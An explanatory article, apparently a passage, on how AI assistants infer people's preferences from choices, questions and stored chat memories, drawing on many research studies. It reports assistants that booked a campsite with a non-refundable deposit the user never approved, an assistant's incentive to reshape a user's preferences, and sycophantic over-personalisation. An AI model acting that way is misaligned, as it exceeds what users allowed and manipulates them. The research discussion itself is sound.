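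Retest studies measure this weight directly. Two sessions with the same person share only the person's usual level, so if that level doesn't change, the correlation between the sessions equals $w$. If the retest correlation is 0.46, an observer predicting the same behaviour on another day should move 46 percent of the way from the average towards what the person did.

The low correlations between different choice tasks suggest adding a fourth variance, for how a person's behaviour on one booking site differs from their behaviour elsewhere. If this variance is also 1, a hundred choices over ten sessions on the same site give a weight of only 0.47 for predicting the user's general preferences. If each session took place on a different site, the weight would be 0.81. An assistant that observes a user on only one site can therefore become very good at predicting her choices there while still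 having little information about what she wants elsewhere.

### Short records of many people

The assistant cannot learn these variances from the session. The scatter of the user's hundred choices shows how noisy they are, but their average of 40 euros could mean that her usual premium is 40 and this was an ordinary day, or that her usual premium is 20 and she badly needed sleep that day.

To separate lasting differences between people from differences between days, the assistant needs at least two sessions from some users. If it had only one session from each of ten thousand users, their averages would have a variance of about 2, but it couldn't tell how much came from each source. If people who paid more than average in the first session also tend to do so in the second, the strength of that tendency shows how much of the variation is lasting. The assistant can then apply this estimate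 to a user it has met only once, assuming she varies from day to day about as much as the others did.

This assumption may be wrong for some users or some kinds of preference. Bagaïni and colleagues found that self-reported attitudes to risk are most stable in middle age, so a session with a 20-year-old may deserve less weight than one with a 45-year-old. The reliability of reported activities ranged from 0.91 for smoking to 0.18 for ethically questionable behaviour, so a reliability estimate from one domain could be badly wrong for another.

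Repeated cross-sections, which sample different people each time, can miss changes that show up in panel data, which follow the same people over time. In the tax-centre experiment, the 203 people who came back reversed more than a quarter of their choices between 2007 and 2008, but the reversals in one direction roughly balanced those in the other. The totals for the two years were therefore almost identical, and anyone who compared only those totals might have concluded that nobody had changed.

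A record of a single session also may not show that someone is following a long-term plan. Suppose a nurse revises with flashcards every evening for three months because she wants to become a midwife. A record of one evening suggests that she enjoys flashcards, and thousands of one-evening records from other students would suggest the same about them. A record of her whole year would show that she stopped on the day of the exam. Online services do keep long records of individuals across visits, but only of what they do online, so a flashcard service might record every card she reviewed but not the exam or her new job.

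### The same two answers, three days later

Developers of language models ask people which of two responses they prefer and train the models on the answers. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) is one of the few recent studies to check whether people would give the same judgement again. Its 87 participants compared pairs of responses to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. One response in each pair drew on stored memories about the participant and the other did not. Ten participants came back after three days and judged some of the same pairs without seeing their earlier answers.

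When participants repeated 75 comparisons, they preferred the same response in 51 of them, or 68 percent. They chose the same response 74 percent of the time if they had first called it much better, and 59 percent if they had called it slightly better. With so few comparisons, this difference could be due to chance, but the researchers considered the slight preferences too inconsistent to use when testing their model.

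Two judgements would agree 68 percent of the time if people picked the response they really prefer with probability 0.8 on each occasion, independently. They would pick it twice with probability 0.64 and reject it twice with probability 0.04. After one judgement, an observer with no other information should therefore be about 80 percent sure that the person prefers the chosen response. This calculation ignores people who changed their minds to "about the same". It also concerns only one pair of responses, so concluding that the person has a lasting taste for a certain style of answer would require a further inference.

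People may be more consistent when describing responses than when choosing between them. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two AI responses were, then rated some pairs again after a delay with the order reversed. Their ratings were highly stable. The two studies used different people, materials and scales, so the contrast is only suggestive.

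Some judgements of AI responses vary so much that they may not express a preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked at PRISM, a dataset in which people scored responses from language models out of 100. One person scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model at 87 one time and 54 another.

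Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which the same person had given an identical response scores at least 15 points apart, and classified 25 as non-attitudes, answers people give without having an opinion. The political scientist Philip Converse made non-attitudes well known in 1964, when he found that people's answers to some political questions had little correlation with their answers months earlier. The 44 cases were selected for their inconsistency, so they can't be used to estimate how common non-attitudes are. In a wider set of 683 pairs of identical or nearly identical items, 20 percent of the pairs had scores from the same person that differed by at least 15 points.

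### Preferences made on the spot

Ghafouri and colleagues attributed another 14 of the 44 cases to constructed preferences. According to this idea, which the psychologist Paul Slovic developed, people often have no stored ranking. They work out a preference when a question requires one, using whatever considerations come to mind. The same person may find the neutral answer about Kanye balanced when they are thinking about fairness and evasive when they want a straight answer.

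The classic evidence is the preference reversal, which Lichtenstein and Slovic reported in 1971. Suppose a man can play one of two bets. The first gives him a 90 percent chance of 4 euros, and the second a 10 percent chance of 40 euros. He chooses the first. But when the experimenter asks for the lowest price at which he would sell each bet, he wants 3.50 euros for the first and 6 euros for the second. His prices imply that he prefers the second bet, even though he chose the first. One explanation is that choosing makes people think about their chances of winning, while naming a price makes them think about the size of the prize.

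More sessions of the same kind would not help an observer here. If the man reverses reliably, an observer who sees only his choices becomes more confident with each session that he prefers the first bet, while an observer who sees only his prices becomes more confident that he prefers the other. Both would also find high test-retest reliability.

Wording can have a similar effect. In another dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful requests to an AI system were. Ghafouri and colleagues picked out three pairs of requests they considered equivalent in meaning. In 17 percent of 281 comparisons, the same person's ratings of the two versions differed by more than 30 points out of 100. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

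In 2016, the economists Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden made a related criticism of behavioural economics for commonly assuming that inside every error-prone person is a rational agent with consistent preferences, which an analyst could recover by removing the errors. They argued that psychology gives no reason to believe in this agent. If they are right, subtracting Alice's impatience from her behaviour may not leave a consistent ranking of doughnuts and lunch. Her ranking could still depend on whether someone asks her to choose or to name a price.

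Not all preferences behave like this, and researchers can test which ones do. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that some preferences are genuine, and that these tend to stay the same over time and under different wordings, predict what people do, and fit with their related attitudes. Frey and colleagues' general risk score is stable over time. *The Use of Nonmonetary Outcomes in Health-Related Delay Discounting Research*, a review, reports that people's impatience about money is about as reliable after a year as their personality traits. This implies more stability than the correlation of 0.46 at the tax centre, since Meier and Sprenger put the figure for major personality traits at 0.6 to 0.8.

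A preference can also be stable without being stored. If the hotel user decides anew on each trip what a quiet room is worth to her, but always starts from the fact that she sleeps badly, her answers will be similar. The weight formula still applies to her, because it requires only that she differ from other people in a lasting way.

Making the same choice in every session does not show that a person wants what they choose. For example, a man who smokes after lunch every day would show the same behavior on any retest, even if he longed to quit.

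### When the session changes the preference

A first session can also change the preferences that the second one measures. Suppose an assistant shows a thrifty traveller photographs of spa hotels for half an hour. Before the session, the value of a spa weekend to her, minus its price, was −20. Afterwards it is 30, and she books one.

Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, developed a formal model for such cases. In the usual models a person has one fixed reward function. Theirs has a whole family of them, written

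$$R_\theta(s, a, s')$$

where $s$ is the situation, $a$ is what the assistant does, $s'$ is the situation that follows, and $\theta$ stands for what the person wants at the time. The assistant's actions can change $\theta$. The same booking therefore scores −20 under the traveller's earlier reward function and 30 under her later one.

An assistant that tries to maximise the later score has a reason to show her the photographs whether or not she would have wanted that influence. An assistant that goes by the earlier score avoids this problem, but would also refuse to book a spa for someone who had tried one and discovered she loved it. Carroll and colleagues compared eight definitions of what an aligned assistant should aim for and found that each either may fail to prevent undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical.

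Testing the traveller again a month later would not show what she wanted before she saw the photographs. If a spa weekend is still worth 30 to her, she now has a stable preference, but the assistant may have created it. The company could test for this by showing the photographs to a random half of its new users and, a month later, comparing what the two halves will pay for a spa weekend. That would show the average effect of the photographs, but not how much this traveller liked spas before she saw them.

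## Five flight choices: how a language model updates, and what asking adds

An assistant that doesn't change what a traveller wants still has to learn it, usually from very few choices. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models do this. In each of five rounds, the model sees three flights, recommends one to a simulated traveller, and then learns which one the traveller wanted. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. The traveller never describes their preferences, so the model has to infer them from the choices.

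Each traveller has a weight of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 for each of four flight features. For price, −1 means a strong preference for cheap flights and 1 a strong preference for expensive ones. The traveller multiplies each feature of a flight, on a scale from 0 to 1, by its weight, adds up the results and picks the flight with the highest total. There are $5^4 - 1 = 624$ possible travellers, excluding the one who is indifferent to every feature.

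### The exact calculation

With only 624 possible travellers, a program can apply Bayes' rule exactly. Qiu and colleagues call this program the Bayesian Assistant. It starts by giving every traveller the same probability. After each choice, it discards the travellers who would have chosen differently, averages the remaining travellers' numbers, and recommends the flight that scores best on that average.

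A smaller version with two features shows how this works. Suppose nobody wants to pay more or fly for longer, so the numbers for price and duration can only be 0, −0.5 or −1. That leaves eight possible travellers. One of them, Marta, has −1 for price and −0.5 for duration.

| Flight | Price | Duration | Marta's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.9 | −0.55 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.2 | −1.00 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.60 |

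Marta narrowly prefers A. Two other travellers who don't mind a long flight would also take it, one who cares strongly about price and one who cares weakly. The assistant discards the other five and gives these three a probability of one third each. They average −0.83 for price and −0.17 for duration.

For her next trip, Marta can take flight D (price 0.2, duration 0.9) or flight E (price 0.4, duration 0.3). The assistant calculates a total of −0.32 for D and −0.38 for E, so it recommends D. Marta prefers E, which is worth −0.55 to her, while D is worth −0.65. The assistant reasoned correctly from evidence that fit three travellers, two of whom would have wanted D.

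In the full task, Qiu and colleagues tested every assistant on 100 new sets of three flights after each round. The Bayesian Assistant recommended the right flight 58 percent of the time after one round and 81 percent after five. Guessing would be right 33 percent of the time.

### How much five choices can reveal

Five choices are too few to identify every traveller, however well the assistant reasons. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. One choice among three flights carries at most $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits, so five choices carry at most 7.92 bits. Telling 624 travellers apart takes $\log_2 624 \approx 9.29$ bits.

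Counting sequences of choices gives the same limit. Five rounds can produce at most $3^5 = 243$ different sequences, so some travellers must share one. Six rounds can produce up to 729. An assistant therefore needs at least six rounds to be certain of identifying any traveller, and more if some sets of flights reveal little.

Some travellers would remain indistinguishable after any number of rounds. Eighty of the 624 have numbers exactly half those of another traveller, with −0.5 in place of −1 and 0.5 in place of 1. The two always choose the same flights, so the assistant can serve both equally well without knowing which one it is serving. It can also do well without identifying the exact traveller in other cases, because travellers with similar numbers usually want the same flight.

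The simulated travellers' preferences are much easier to infer than real people's. The travellers never choose by mistake, have no habits and want the same things in every round. Their preferences in the session are therefore their persistent ones, so the task tests only how well a model infers preferences from choices. Five choices for one real trip would share a budget and a deadline, like the eleven clicks on budget hotels.

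### What the language models did

Qiu and colleagues tested eight language models from 2024 and early 2025. Five gained three percentage points or less between the first and fifth rounds. The best, Llama 3 70B, rose from 45 to 58 percent, a level the Bayesian Assistant had reached after one round.

People found the task hard too. When 720 participants took the assistant's role for 48 of the simulated travellers, their accuracy rose from 39 to 47 percent. They did better than the small models and slightly worse than the larger ones.

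The accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 9B stayed at 37 percent, and neither thirty rounds nor instructions to reason step by step helped much. When the researchers asked it to rate the traveller's preferences and put its ratings into the formula, the resulting recommendations were right 48 percent of the time. The model had evidently learned something about the traveller that its own recommendations didn't reflect. Even when the researchers gave it the Bayesian Assistant's estimates of the preferences, its recommendations were right only 38 percent of the time.

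The researchers then trained three of the smaller models on 6,240 example conversations, all about flights. In one version of the examples, the assistant always recommended the flight the traveller wanted. In the other, it made the Bayesian Assistant's recommendations, including the wrong ones. The table shows Gemma's accuracy after five rounds.

| Task | Before training | Trained on correct answers | Trained on Bayesian guesses | Reference |
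|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | 37% | 61% | 76% | 81% (Bayesian Assistant) |
| Hotels | 37% | 53% | 66% | 81% (Bayesian Assistant) |
| Web shopping | 54% | 61% | 73% | 84% (trained on shopping) |

The other two models also did best in all three tasks after training on the guesses. The shopping result matters most for real assistants, because the products were real and nobody could list in advance all the preferences a shopper might have, such as wanting a machine-washable shirt in size XL.

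The Bayesian Assistant's guesses, even wrong ones, teach better than correct answers because they follow from the user's earlier choices, and the model can learn how. No assistant can know in the first round what a stranger wants, so a correct recommendation at that point doesn't follow from anything the model has seen. Random mistakes don't have this benefit. Gemma reached only 45 percent when it was trained on correct answers with 40 percent replaced by random errors.

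In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) examined the internal activity of the trained versions of Gemma. The version trained on guesses made the same recommendation as the Bayesian Assistant 84 percent of the time, and the version trained on correct answers did so 69 percent of the time. The researchers then altered each model's internal activity to represent a different belief about the traveller, such as that they strongly dislike high prices. The model trained on guesses responded correctly 77 percent of the time, averaged over cases where the new belief should have changed the recommendation and cases where it should not. The model trained on correct answers did so 52 percent of the time, close to chance, so its recommendations seem to have depended little on its beliefs.

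*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) also found a gap between inferring what a person is like and using that inference. It showed models a person's film ratings one at a time. Larger models were better at identifying which of four types of viewer the person was, but they did not reliably use this to predict accurately how the person would rate another film.

Both studies appeared in 2026 but used models from the same generation as those in Qiu and colleagues' study, so their scores are weak evidence about current assistants. *PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Its simulated users express their needs during the conversation. One traveller might want a detailed comparison, for example, and another a clear recommendation. Models that did the task well did not necessarily meet these needs, and the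 models that met them best in one domain were not always the best in another. Because the users say what they want, the test doesn't measure how well models infer preferences from choices alone.

### When the travellers are real

Qiu and colleagues also recruited 500 people to act as travellers. Each rated how much they cared about the four features and then chose flights in five rounds. The untrained models did well with these people from the start, since they could rely on common preferences such as low prices, but they did not improve. In *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2026) describe this as a simple heuristic of assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option. It works for most people, but a traveller who would pay more to leave after breakfast could choose later flights in all five rounds and still get the cheapest one recommended.

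The models trained on Bayesian guesses did better with real people than the Bayesian Assistant did. People sometimes chose flights that contradicted their own ratings, and the Bayesian Assistant permanently discards any set of preferences that would not have led to the observed choice. If Marta misread a price and took flight B, the Assistant would rule out her actual preferences, and nothing she chose later could restore them. A softmax choice model would avoid this by giving mistakes a small probability. In a test with simulated travellers, the trained Gemma was more accurate than the Bayesian Assistant when 10 to 60 percent of the choices were mistakes.

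*Agentic-Priors* (2026) instead uses a language model to estimate what a user is likely to want, such as how much they would pay for a feature, and uses these estimates as the prior for an ordinary Bayesian calculation. Predicting the choices directly with the language model was never significantly better, and was up to 18 percentage points less accurate. On most datasets, a prior based only on a description of the task was almost as useful as one that also used the user's characteristics, so the language model was most useful for its general knowledge of people.

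### Assuming that people are more rational than they are

A language model's assumptions about people in general may also be wrong. In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) asked five models to predict how people choose between gambles. For instance, a person might choose between 45 dollars for certain and a 50 percent chance of 100 dollars. The gamble has the higher expected value, 50 dollars, but many people would take the certain 45.

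The researchers compared the predictions with people's answers to 9,831 such problems. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with the rule of always taking the higher expected value. People's choices correlated with that rule at only 0.48, and with GPT-4o's predictions at 0.61. When the researchers asked GPT-4o what monkeys would choose, its predictions were less rational and closer to what people had chosen.

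Liu and colleagues then tested whether models could infer preferences from choices, using the 47 choices that Jern and colleagues had shown to people. The models ranked the choices by how strongly each suggested a liking for item X. When the items were sweets, GPT-4o's ranking correlated with people's at 0.97. GPT-4o therefore interpreted others' choices much as people do, including by treating those choices as rational.

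An assistant that shares this assumption can misread an ordinary booking. Suppose a traveller pays 30 euros extra to be able to cancel a 200-euro ticket for a full refund. If she cared only about expected value, she would do this only if she thought she had at least a 15 percent chance of cancelling. The assistant might conclude that her plans are uncertain, when she just dislikes the thought of losing 200 euros.

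Later studies have mostly tested how models choose when they take a person's place or answer for themselves. In *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), language models simulated the participants in business experiments and on average came closer to the optimal decisions than people had. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that reasoning models maximise expected gains unless their instructions say otherwise. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that as models became more advanced, their answers to questions about preferences became more like people's, while their answers to questions about beliefs were often rational. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) concludes that models still make decisions through different mechanisms than people do. But a model can choose differently from people and still predict them well, so these results don't settle whether current models overestimate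 how rational their users are.

### When the person can teach

The simulated travellers choose flights as if nobody were learning from them. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues described an alternative in which a person and a machine both act and both score points according to the person's reward function, which only the person knows. Researchers now call this an assistance game.

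The machine starts with a prior over reward functions and treats whatever the person does as evidence. It scores well only by giving the person what they really want, so it has a reason to find out what that is, for example by watching or asking, and to hold back from actions the person might not want.

The person has a reason to make their choices informative. If Marta takes flight A, the one she likes best, the assistant will recommend D for her next trip, which is worth 0.10 less to her than E. Flight C is worth 0.05 less to her than A, but it is the choice of travellers who care at least as much about duration as about price, so if she takes it, the assistant will recommend E next time. Choosing C therefore leaves her 0.05 better off over the two trips.

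An assistant that took her choice of C literally would rule out Marta's true preferences, under which she should have taken A. It would recommend the right flight next time, but for the wrong reason. In an assistance game, the assistant can allow for the chance that she is teaching and keep her true preferences among the possibilities. This works only if she is teaching. If she doesn't know that the assistant learns from her bookings, it may read lessons into them that she never intended.

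### Choosing a question

Marta could avoid the cost of a worse flight by telling the assistant what she wants, if it asked. One way to choose a question is by expected information gain, which is how much the answer should reduce the assistant's uncertainty on average:

$$\text{gain}(q) = H(\text{now}) - \mathbb{E}\big[H(\text{after the answer to } q)\big]$$

Here $H$ is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. It is 1.58 when three travellers are equally likely and zero when one is certain.

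After Marta takes flight A, three equally likely travellers remain, with an entropy of 1.58 bits. Asking "Does the length of a flight matter to you?" separates her from the other two. A yes leaves no uncertainty, while a no, which has probability $\tfrac{2}{3}$, leaves two travellers and 1 bit of entropy. The expected gain is therefore $1.58 - \tfrac{2}{3} \times 1 \approx 0.92$ bits.

Questions can reveal preferences faster than choices. An answer on a five-point scale gives up to 2.32 bits of information. In the full flight task, four honest answers, one about each feature, would identify any of the 624 travellers. Identifying them from their choices would take at least six rounds.

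With real users, someone first has to think of the questions. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023) prompts a language model to ask them. It tries yes-or-no questions, open questions, and examples for the user to judge, which can bring up cases the user had not considered. Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, calculate which comparison would be most informative and have a language model put it into everyday words. In their user studies, this worked better than earlier methods that relied on language models or on the calculation alone.

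More recent methods also include a rule for when to stop asking questions. *VISTA* (2026) selects survey questions by how much they should reveal about a person's answers to other questions. It stops when the best remaining question would reveal less than a set fraction of what the best question would have revealed at the start, so some people answer more questions than others.

The assistant also has to estimate how different users would answer. *APRICOT* (2024), a system for household robots, does this by having a language model simulate a user with each set of preferences. But if language models treat people as more rational than they are, the simulated answers will be more consistent than real ones, and the assistant will overestimate how much it can learn from a question.

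### When a question is worth its cost

An informative question may not help the assistant choose a flight. Instead of asking Marta about duration, the assistant could ask whether price matters to her a lot or only a little. Her answer would also separate one of the three remaining travellers from the other two, so the expected gain is again 0.92 bits. But the assistant would recommend flight D whatever she answered.

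Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, therefore judge a question by how much it should improve the decision. In their rule, the value of a question $q$ is

$$\text{VoI}(q) = \sum_y P(y \mid q)\,\max_a EU(a \mid y) - \max_a EU(a)$$

where $y$ is a possible answer, $a$ is something the assistant could do, and $EU$ is its expected utility for the user. The assistant asks the question with the highest value if that value exceeds the cost of asking, and otherwise it acts.

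The question about duration has a one in three chance of changing the recommendation from D to E. That change would be worth 0.10 to Marta, so the question is worth about 0.03 on average. If the price scale covers a range of 600 euros, 0.10 equals 60 euros and the question is worth 20 euros on average. The assistant should ask unless answering would bother her more than losing 20 euros.

An answer is worth more if it also holds for later trips. If the assistant expected to make the same decision on ten trips and knew that Marta's preference would last, the question would be worth 200 euros. If the preference had an even chance of lasting, and an outdated answer had no effect on later trips, the value would be $20 + 0.5 \times 9 \times 20 = 110$ euros. It would be lower if an outdated answer made some of those bookings worse. The value of a question thus depends partly on how stable the preference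 is, which the assistant cannot learn from the first session.

Dong and colleagues tested their rule with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing games, medical diagnosis, online shopping and a version of the flight task with eight features. They compared it with asking a fixed number of questions and with asking until the model reached a set level of confidence. The rule matched or beat the best-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 comparisons. It also made the model ask more questions when more was at stake. When a correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much as a correctly guessed animal, the model kept asking about symptoms after it would have stopped asking about animals.

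The rule did worse when the penalty for asking questions was higher. On guessing and diagnosis problems with Gemini 2.5 Flash, it scored 5.01 with a penalty of 0.05 per question, compared with 3.65 for the best alternative. With a penalty of 0.20, it scored −0.96, while an assistant that asked nothing would have scored zero. The rule relies on the model's own estimates of what the user wants, and it will ask too many questions if the effect of an answer on those estimates is larger than it should be.

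Some agents ask too few questions, and others ask too many. *iPrefBench* (2026) gives phone assistants tasks with missing details, some recorded in the user's history and others known only to the user. The best assistant obtained just 44.3 percent of the details it could get only by asking. In *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow* (2026), an agent asks about preferences that may help with later tasks as well as the current one. When the researchers stopped it from considering the penalty for asking, it asked 1.79 times as many questions and did worse overall once they applied the penalty to each one.

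The right number of questions also depends on how much weight the designer gives to the users who fare worst. *When to Ask a Question* (2026) uses 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi. Its assistant asks about some kinds and fills in the rest with the most likely answers. If the assistant stops asking early, someone with common tastes loses little, but it may guess most of the remaining answers wrong for someone with unusual tastes.

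### What an answer is worth

The calculations so far assume that Marta answers honestly, knows what she wants and is not influenced by the question. Suppose the assistant asks a leading question, such as "Would you like to avoid a tiring eleven-hour journey?" Marta might say yes with probability 0.95 if duration matters to her, and 0.7 even if it doesn't, because few people would ask for a tiring journey. A yes then multiplies the odds that duration matters by only about 1.4. If the probabilities for a neutral question were 0.9 and 0.1, a yes would multiply the odds by 9.

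An assistant that writes its own questions can easily make them leading, since it is likely to ask about whatever it already suspects. It could check by asking about the other side of the trade-off later in the session, for example whether Marta would accept a longer flight to save 100 euros. If she says yes to both this and the original question, the assistant has learned little about how she weighs time against money. The check adds another question, though, and Marta may try to stay consistent with her earlier answer.

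People asked about their preferences sometimes don't know the answer. They often misjudge how much habit affects them, and a traveller who has never changed planes can only guess whether a 50-minute connection would worry her. In Qiu and colleagues' test with real people, participants rated their preferences just before choosing flights, and some still chose flights that didn't match their ratings. They may have rated or chosen carelessly, or found out what mattered to them only when they saw real options.

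*Beyond expert users* (2026) studies simulated shoppers who form their preferences as they learn about the products. No model recovered more than 54 percent of what a shopper wanted, even after using every turn available. One fifth of GPT-5.2's questions only asked shoppers to confirm something they had already said clearly. None of the models offered to explain the technical features, though a shopper who doesn't know what a feature does can't say whether they want it.

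An assistant could tell the traveller who has never changed planes what happens if she misses a connection, then show her two flights that differ only in layover length. Her choice would be better informed than if she had answered immediately, but it might depend on how alarming the explanation was.

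## One conversation turned into a stored preference: memory in chat assistants

Many chat assistants now have a memory that saves what they learn about a user, which would otherwise be lost when the conversation ends. Suppose a programmer asks one to rewrite a snippet in ANSI C, an old standard of the C language, because the machine in his lab accepts nothing newer. If the assistant saves "prefers C code in ANSI C", it may keep giving him code in the old standard long after he has left the lab.

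### From conversation to memory

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MemBubble*, describe memory as two operations that happen before the model answers. If $\mathcal{H}$ is the record of past conversations and $q$ is a new request, then

$$\mathcal{M} = W(\mathcal{H}), \qquad r = R(\mathcal{M}, q), \qquad y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid q, r)$$

The writing operation $W$ turns the conversations into a store of memories $\mathcal{M}$. The retrieval operation $R$ selects the memories $r$ that seem relevant to the request, and the language model $\pi$ produces an answer $y$ from the request and those memories.

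For the programmer, this works as follows.

1. Extraction: a language model reads the conversation and writes a short statement about him.
2. Storage: the system adds the statement to its store, perhaps after comparing it with older ones.
3. Retrieval: when he asks for help with another program, the system looks for memories with a similar meaning.
4. Use: the system puts the memories it found into the model's prompt, next to his new request.

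By the fourth step, the model may receive only the words "prefers C code in ANSI C". If the extraction left out the lab machine, the model can't detect that the reason for the preference no longer applies.

Memory systems differ mostly in the first two steps. Mem0 extracts individual facts and, for each one, adds it, updates or deletes an older fact, or does nothing. MemoryBank writes summaries of events and a profile of the user, and can let memories fade if they aren't retrieved. A-Mem keeps the original content in notes and links each note to related ones.

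### What ChatGPT has saved

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Das and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 memories that ChatGPT had saved about users who requested their data from OpenAI and donated it. Only 4 percent of the memories followed an explicit instruction such as "remember", and ChatGPT saved the rest automatically. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) similarly found that 95 percent of 7,051 memory updates were automatic.

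Most of the memories were accurate records. Dash and colleagues had GPT-4o judge how well each one followed from what the user had written, and it rated 77 percent as direct statements or paraphrases, 14 percent as reasonable inferences, 5 percent as weakly supported and 4 percent as unsupported. In one weakly supported case, a user asked for bands like Nirvana and ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana." Some of the low ratings were probably too harsh, because GPT-4o couldn't see files that users had uploaded.

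But an accurate record can still mislead an assistant later. One user asked for help with questions for a job interview, and ChatGPT saved that the user was preparing for the interview. GPT-4o classified this as a good paraphrase, but it was out of date as soon as the interview was over. About half of the memories contained something about the user's state of mind, and 73 percent of those recorded a desire, a category that includes preferences and goals. Dash and colleagues treat desires as relatively durable, but they compared the memories only with the conversations and didn't ask the users weeks later whether they still wanted the same things.

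### A single request for ANSI C

The ANSI C request comes from *MemBubble*. Tan and colleagues wanted to build a test from genuine preferences, so they had a language model check every memory they extracted from real conversations, first for whether the conversation supported it as a statement about the user, and then for whether it went beyond what the conversation showed. A memory that the user prefers ANSI C, based on one request to rewrite one snippet, fails the second check.

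The checking model had to assign each faulty memory to one of six categories. The examples below apply them to the programmer.

| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| No evidence | He never mentioned ANSI C |
| Attitude reversed | He complained about ANSI C, and the memory has him liking it |
| Wrong object | He likes ANSI C, and the memory has him liking C++ |
| Not the user's preference | His supervisor is the one who likes ANSI C |
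| One-off requirement | He needed ANSI C for one snippet |
| Overgeneralised | He likes ANSI C for small devices, and the memory covers all his programs |

Tan and colleagues report that two people who checked a sample of 200 memories agreed with each other 93.5 percent of the time, and with the model 86 and 90.5 percent. They don't report how common each failure was.

A one-off requirement is especially easy to mistake for a preference because the system has understood the request correctly. He did want ANSI C for that request. As with the cheap hotel in Lisbon, the assistant's mistake was to expect the goal to last.

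A system can also overgeneralise when it shortens what it stores. *MemFail* (2026), a set of tests for memory systems, counts it as an error if a system changes a liking for sushi to a liking for Asian food, or a liking for jazz to a liking for music. An assistant that made the first mistake might recommend a curry to someone who can't stand spicy food.

Some stored preferences originate with the assistant. In a case from *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026), an assistant suggests audiobooks read by their authors rather than by celebrities. The user never takes up the suggestion, but it is stored as the user's preference, and a model later cites it to justify a choice. In another case, the assistant had offered to book campsites automatically and the user had not agreed. With only that offer in memory, all three systems tested went ahead with a booking that required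 a non-refundable $95 deposit.

### Ten answers to one question

Even a well-supported preference can affect answers to requests that have little to do with it. To measure this, Tan and colleagues built 1,000 test cases from real people's conversations with chatbots, in 35 languages. They kept only preferences that two additional language models judged clear and stable, and discarded passing moods and isolated requests.

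For each preference, the researchers wrote an open question about the same kind of choice in a different situation. If someone likes to write a certain type of cloud program in Python, for example, the question might be which programming language to teach in an introductory school class. Python is one of several reasonable answers. The researchers then mixed the original conversation with up to 50 unrelated ones, gave the whole history to a memory system, and collected ten answers to the question.

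In one case, a French speaker told a chatbot that the jazz guitarist Pat Metheny was a genius who had opened new musical horizons for her. The test question asked for a musician to represent a country at a diplomatic event. Without memory, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna named Yo-Yo Ma seven times and three other musicians once each. With four of the five memory systems, it named Metheny all ten times. With the fifth, it named him nine times, usually as the representative of France. One of those nine answers included the fact that he is American.

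Tan and colleagues measure the variety of the answers by sorting them into groups. Two answers belong together if a user who had seen one would gain little from seeing the other, so "Yo-Yo Ma" and "Yo-Yo Ma, for the United States" count as the same. If $p_j$ is the share of answers in group $j$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_j p_j \log_2 p_j$$

This is the same quantity that measured an assistant's uncertainty about Marta, applied here to a set of answers. For the ten answers without memory it is

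$$-(0.7\log_2 0.7 + 3 \times 0.1\log_2 0.1) \approx 1.36 \text{ bits}$$

and for ten answers that all name Metheny it is zero.

Across six language models and five memory systems, entropy was on average 34.7 percent lower with a memory system than with the full conversation history. When GPT-5.6 Luna used a memory system, all ten answers were equivalent in about 34 percent of cases, compared with 9.5 percent with the full history and about 6 percent with no history. Among the memory systems, mem0 reduced entropy by 47 percent relative to no memory, and MemoryOS reduced it by 22 percent.

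The full history also contains the conversation about Metheny, yet GPT-5.6 Luna didn't name him once after reading all of it. The difference probably arises because retrieval gives the model the one conversation that resembles the question and leaves out most of the rest. The simplest of the five systems extracts nothing and retrieves whole past conversations in their original wording, yet it still lowered entropy by 23 percent. With four of the systems, the loss of variety tended to shrink as the researchers added more unrelated conversations to the history.

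Users can't easily undo the effect. Adding an instruction to give each user a novel answer made little difference. Neither did raising the temperature above its usual value, which makes a model's word choices more random. Rewording the question ten ways produced more variety, but less than it did without a memory system.

Tan and colleagues measured how far a stored preference narrows the answers to a question in a different situation. Their results don't show that the preferences were wrong. They had removed the doubtful ones, and the woman in the example may always admire Metheny. A narrower range can be welcome, for instance if she wants music for her own birthday, and the researchers accept that people could disagree about whether a preference applies to a particular request. But if a system had saved a one-off request as a preference, it could narrow the answers in the same way without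 a lasting preference to justify it.

### Personal details where they don't help

Researchers call this kind of problem over-personalisation, which *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* describes as using what an assistant knows about someone in ways that can feel unnecessary, distracting, sycophantic or intrusive. In *OP-Bench* (2026), a test of the problem, memory systems retrieved memories even when they were irrelevant to the question, and the language models then gave those memories too much attention. Answers to related questions became more alike, as in *MemBubble*, and their wording became more deferential.

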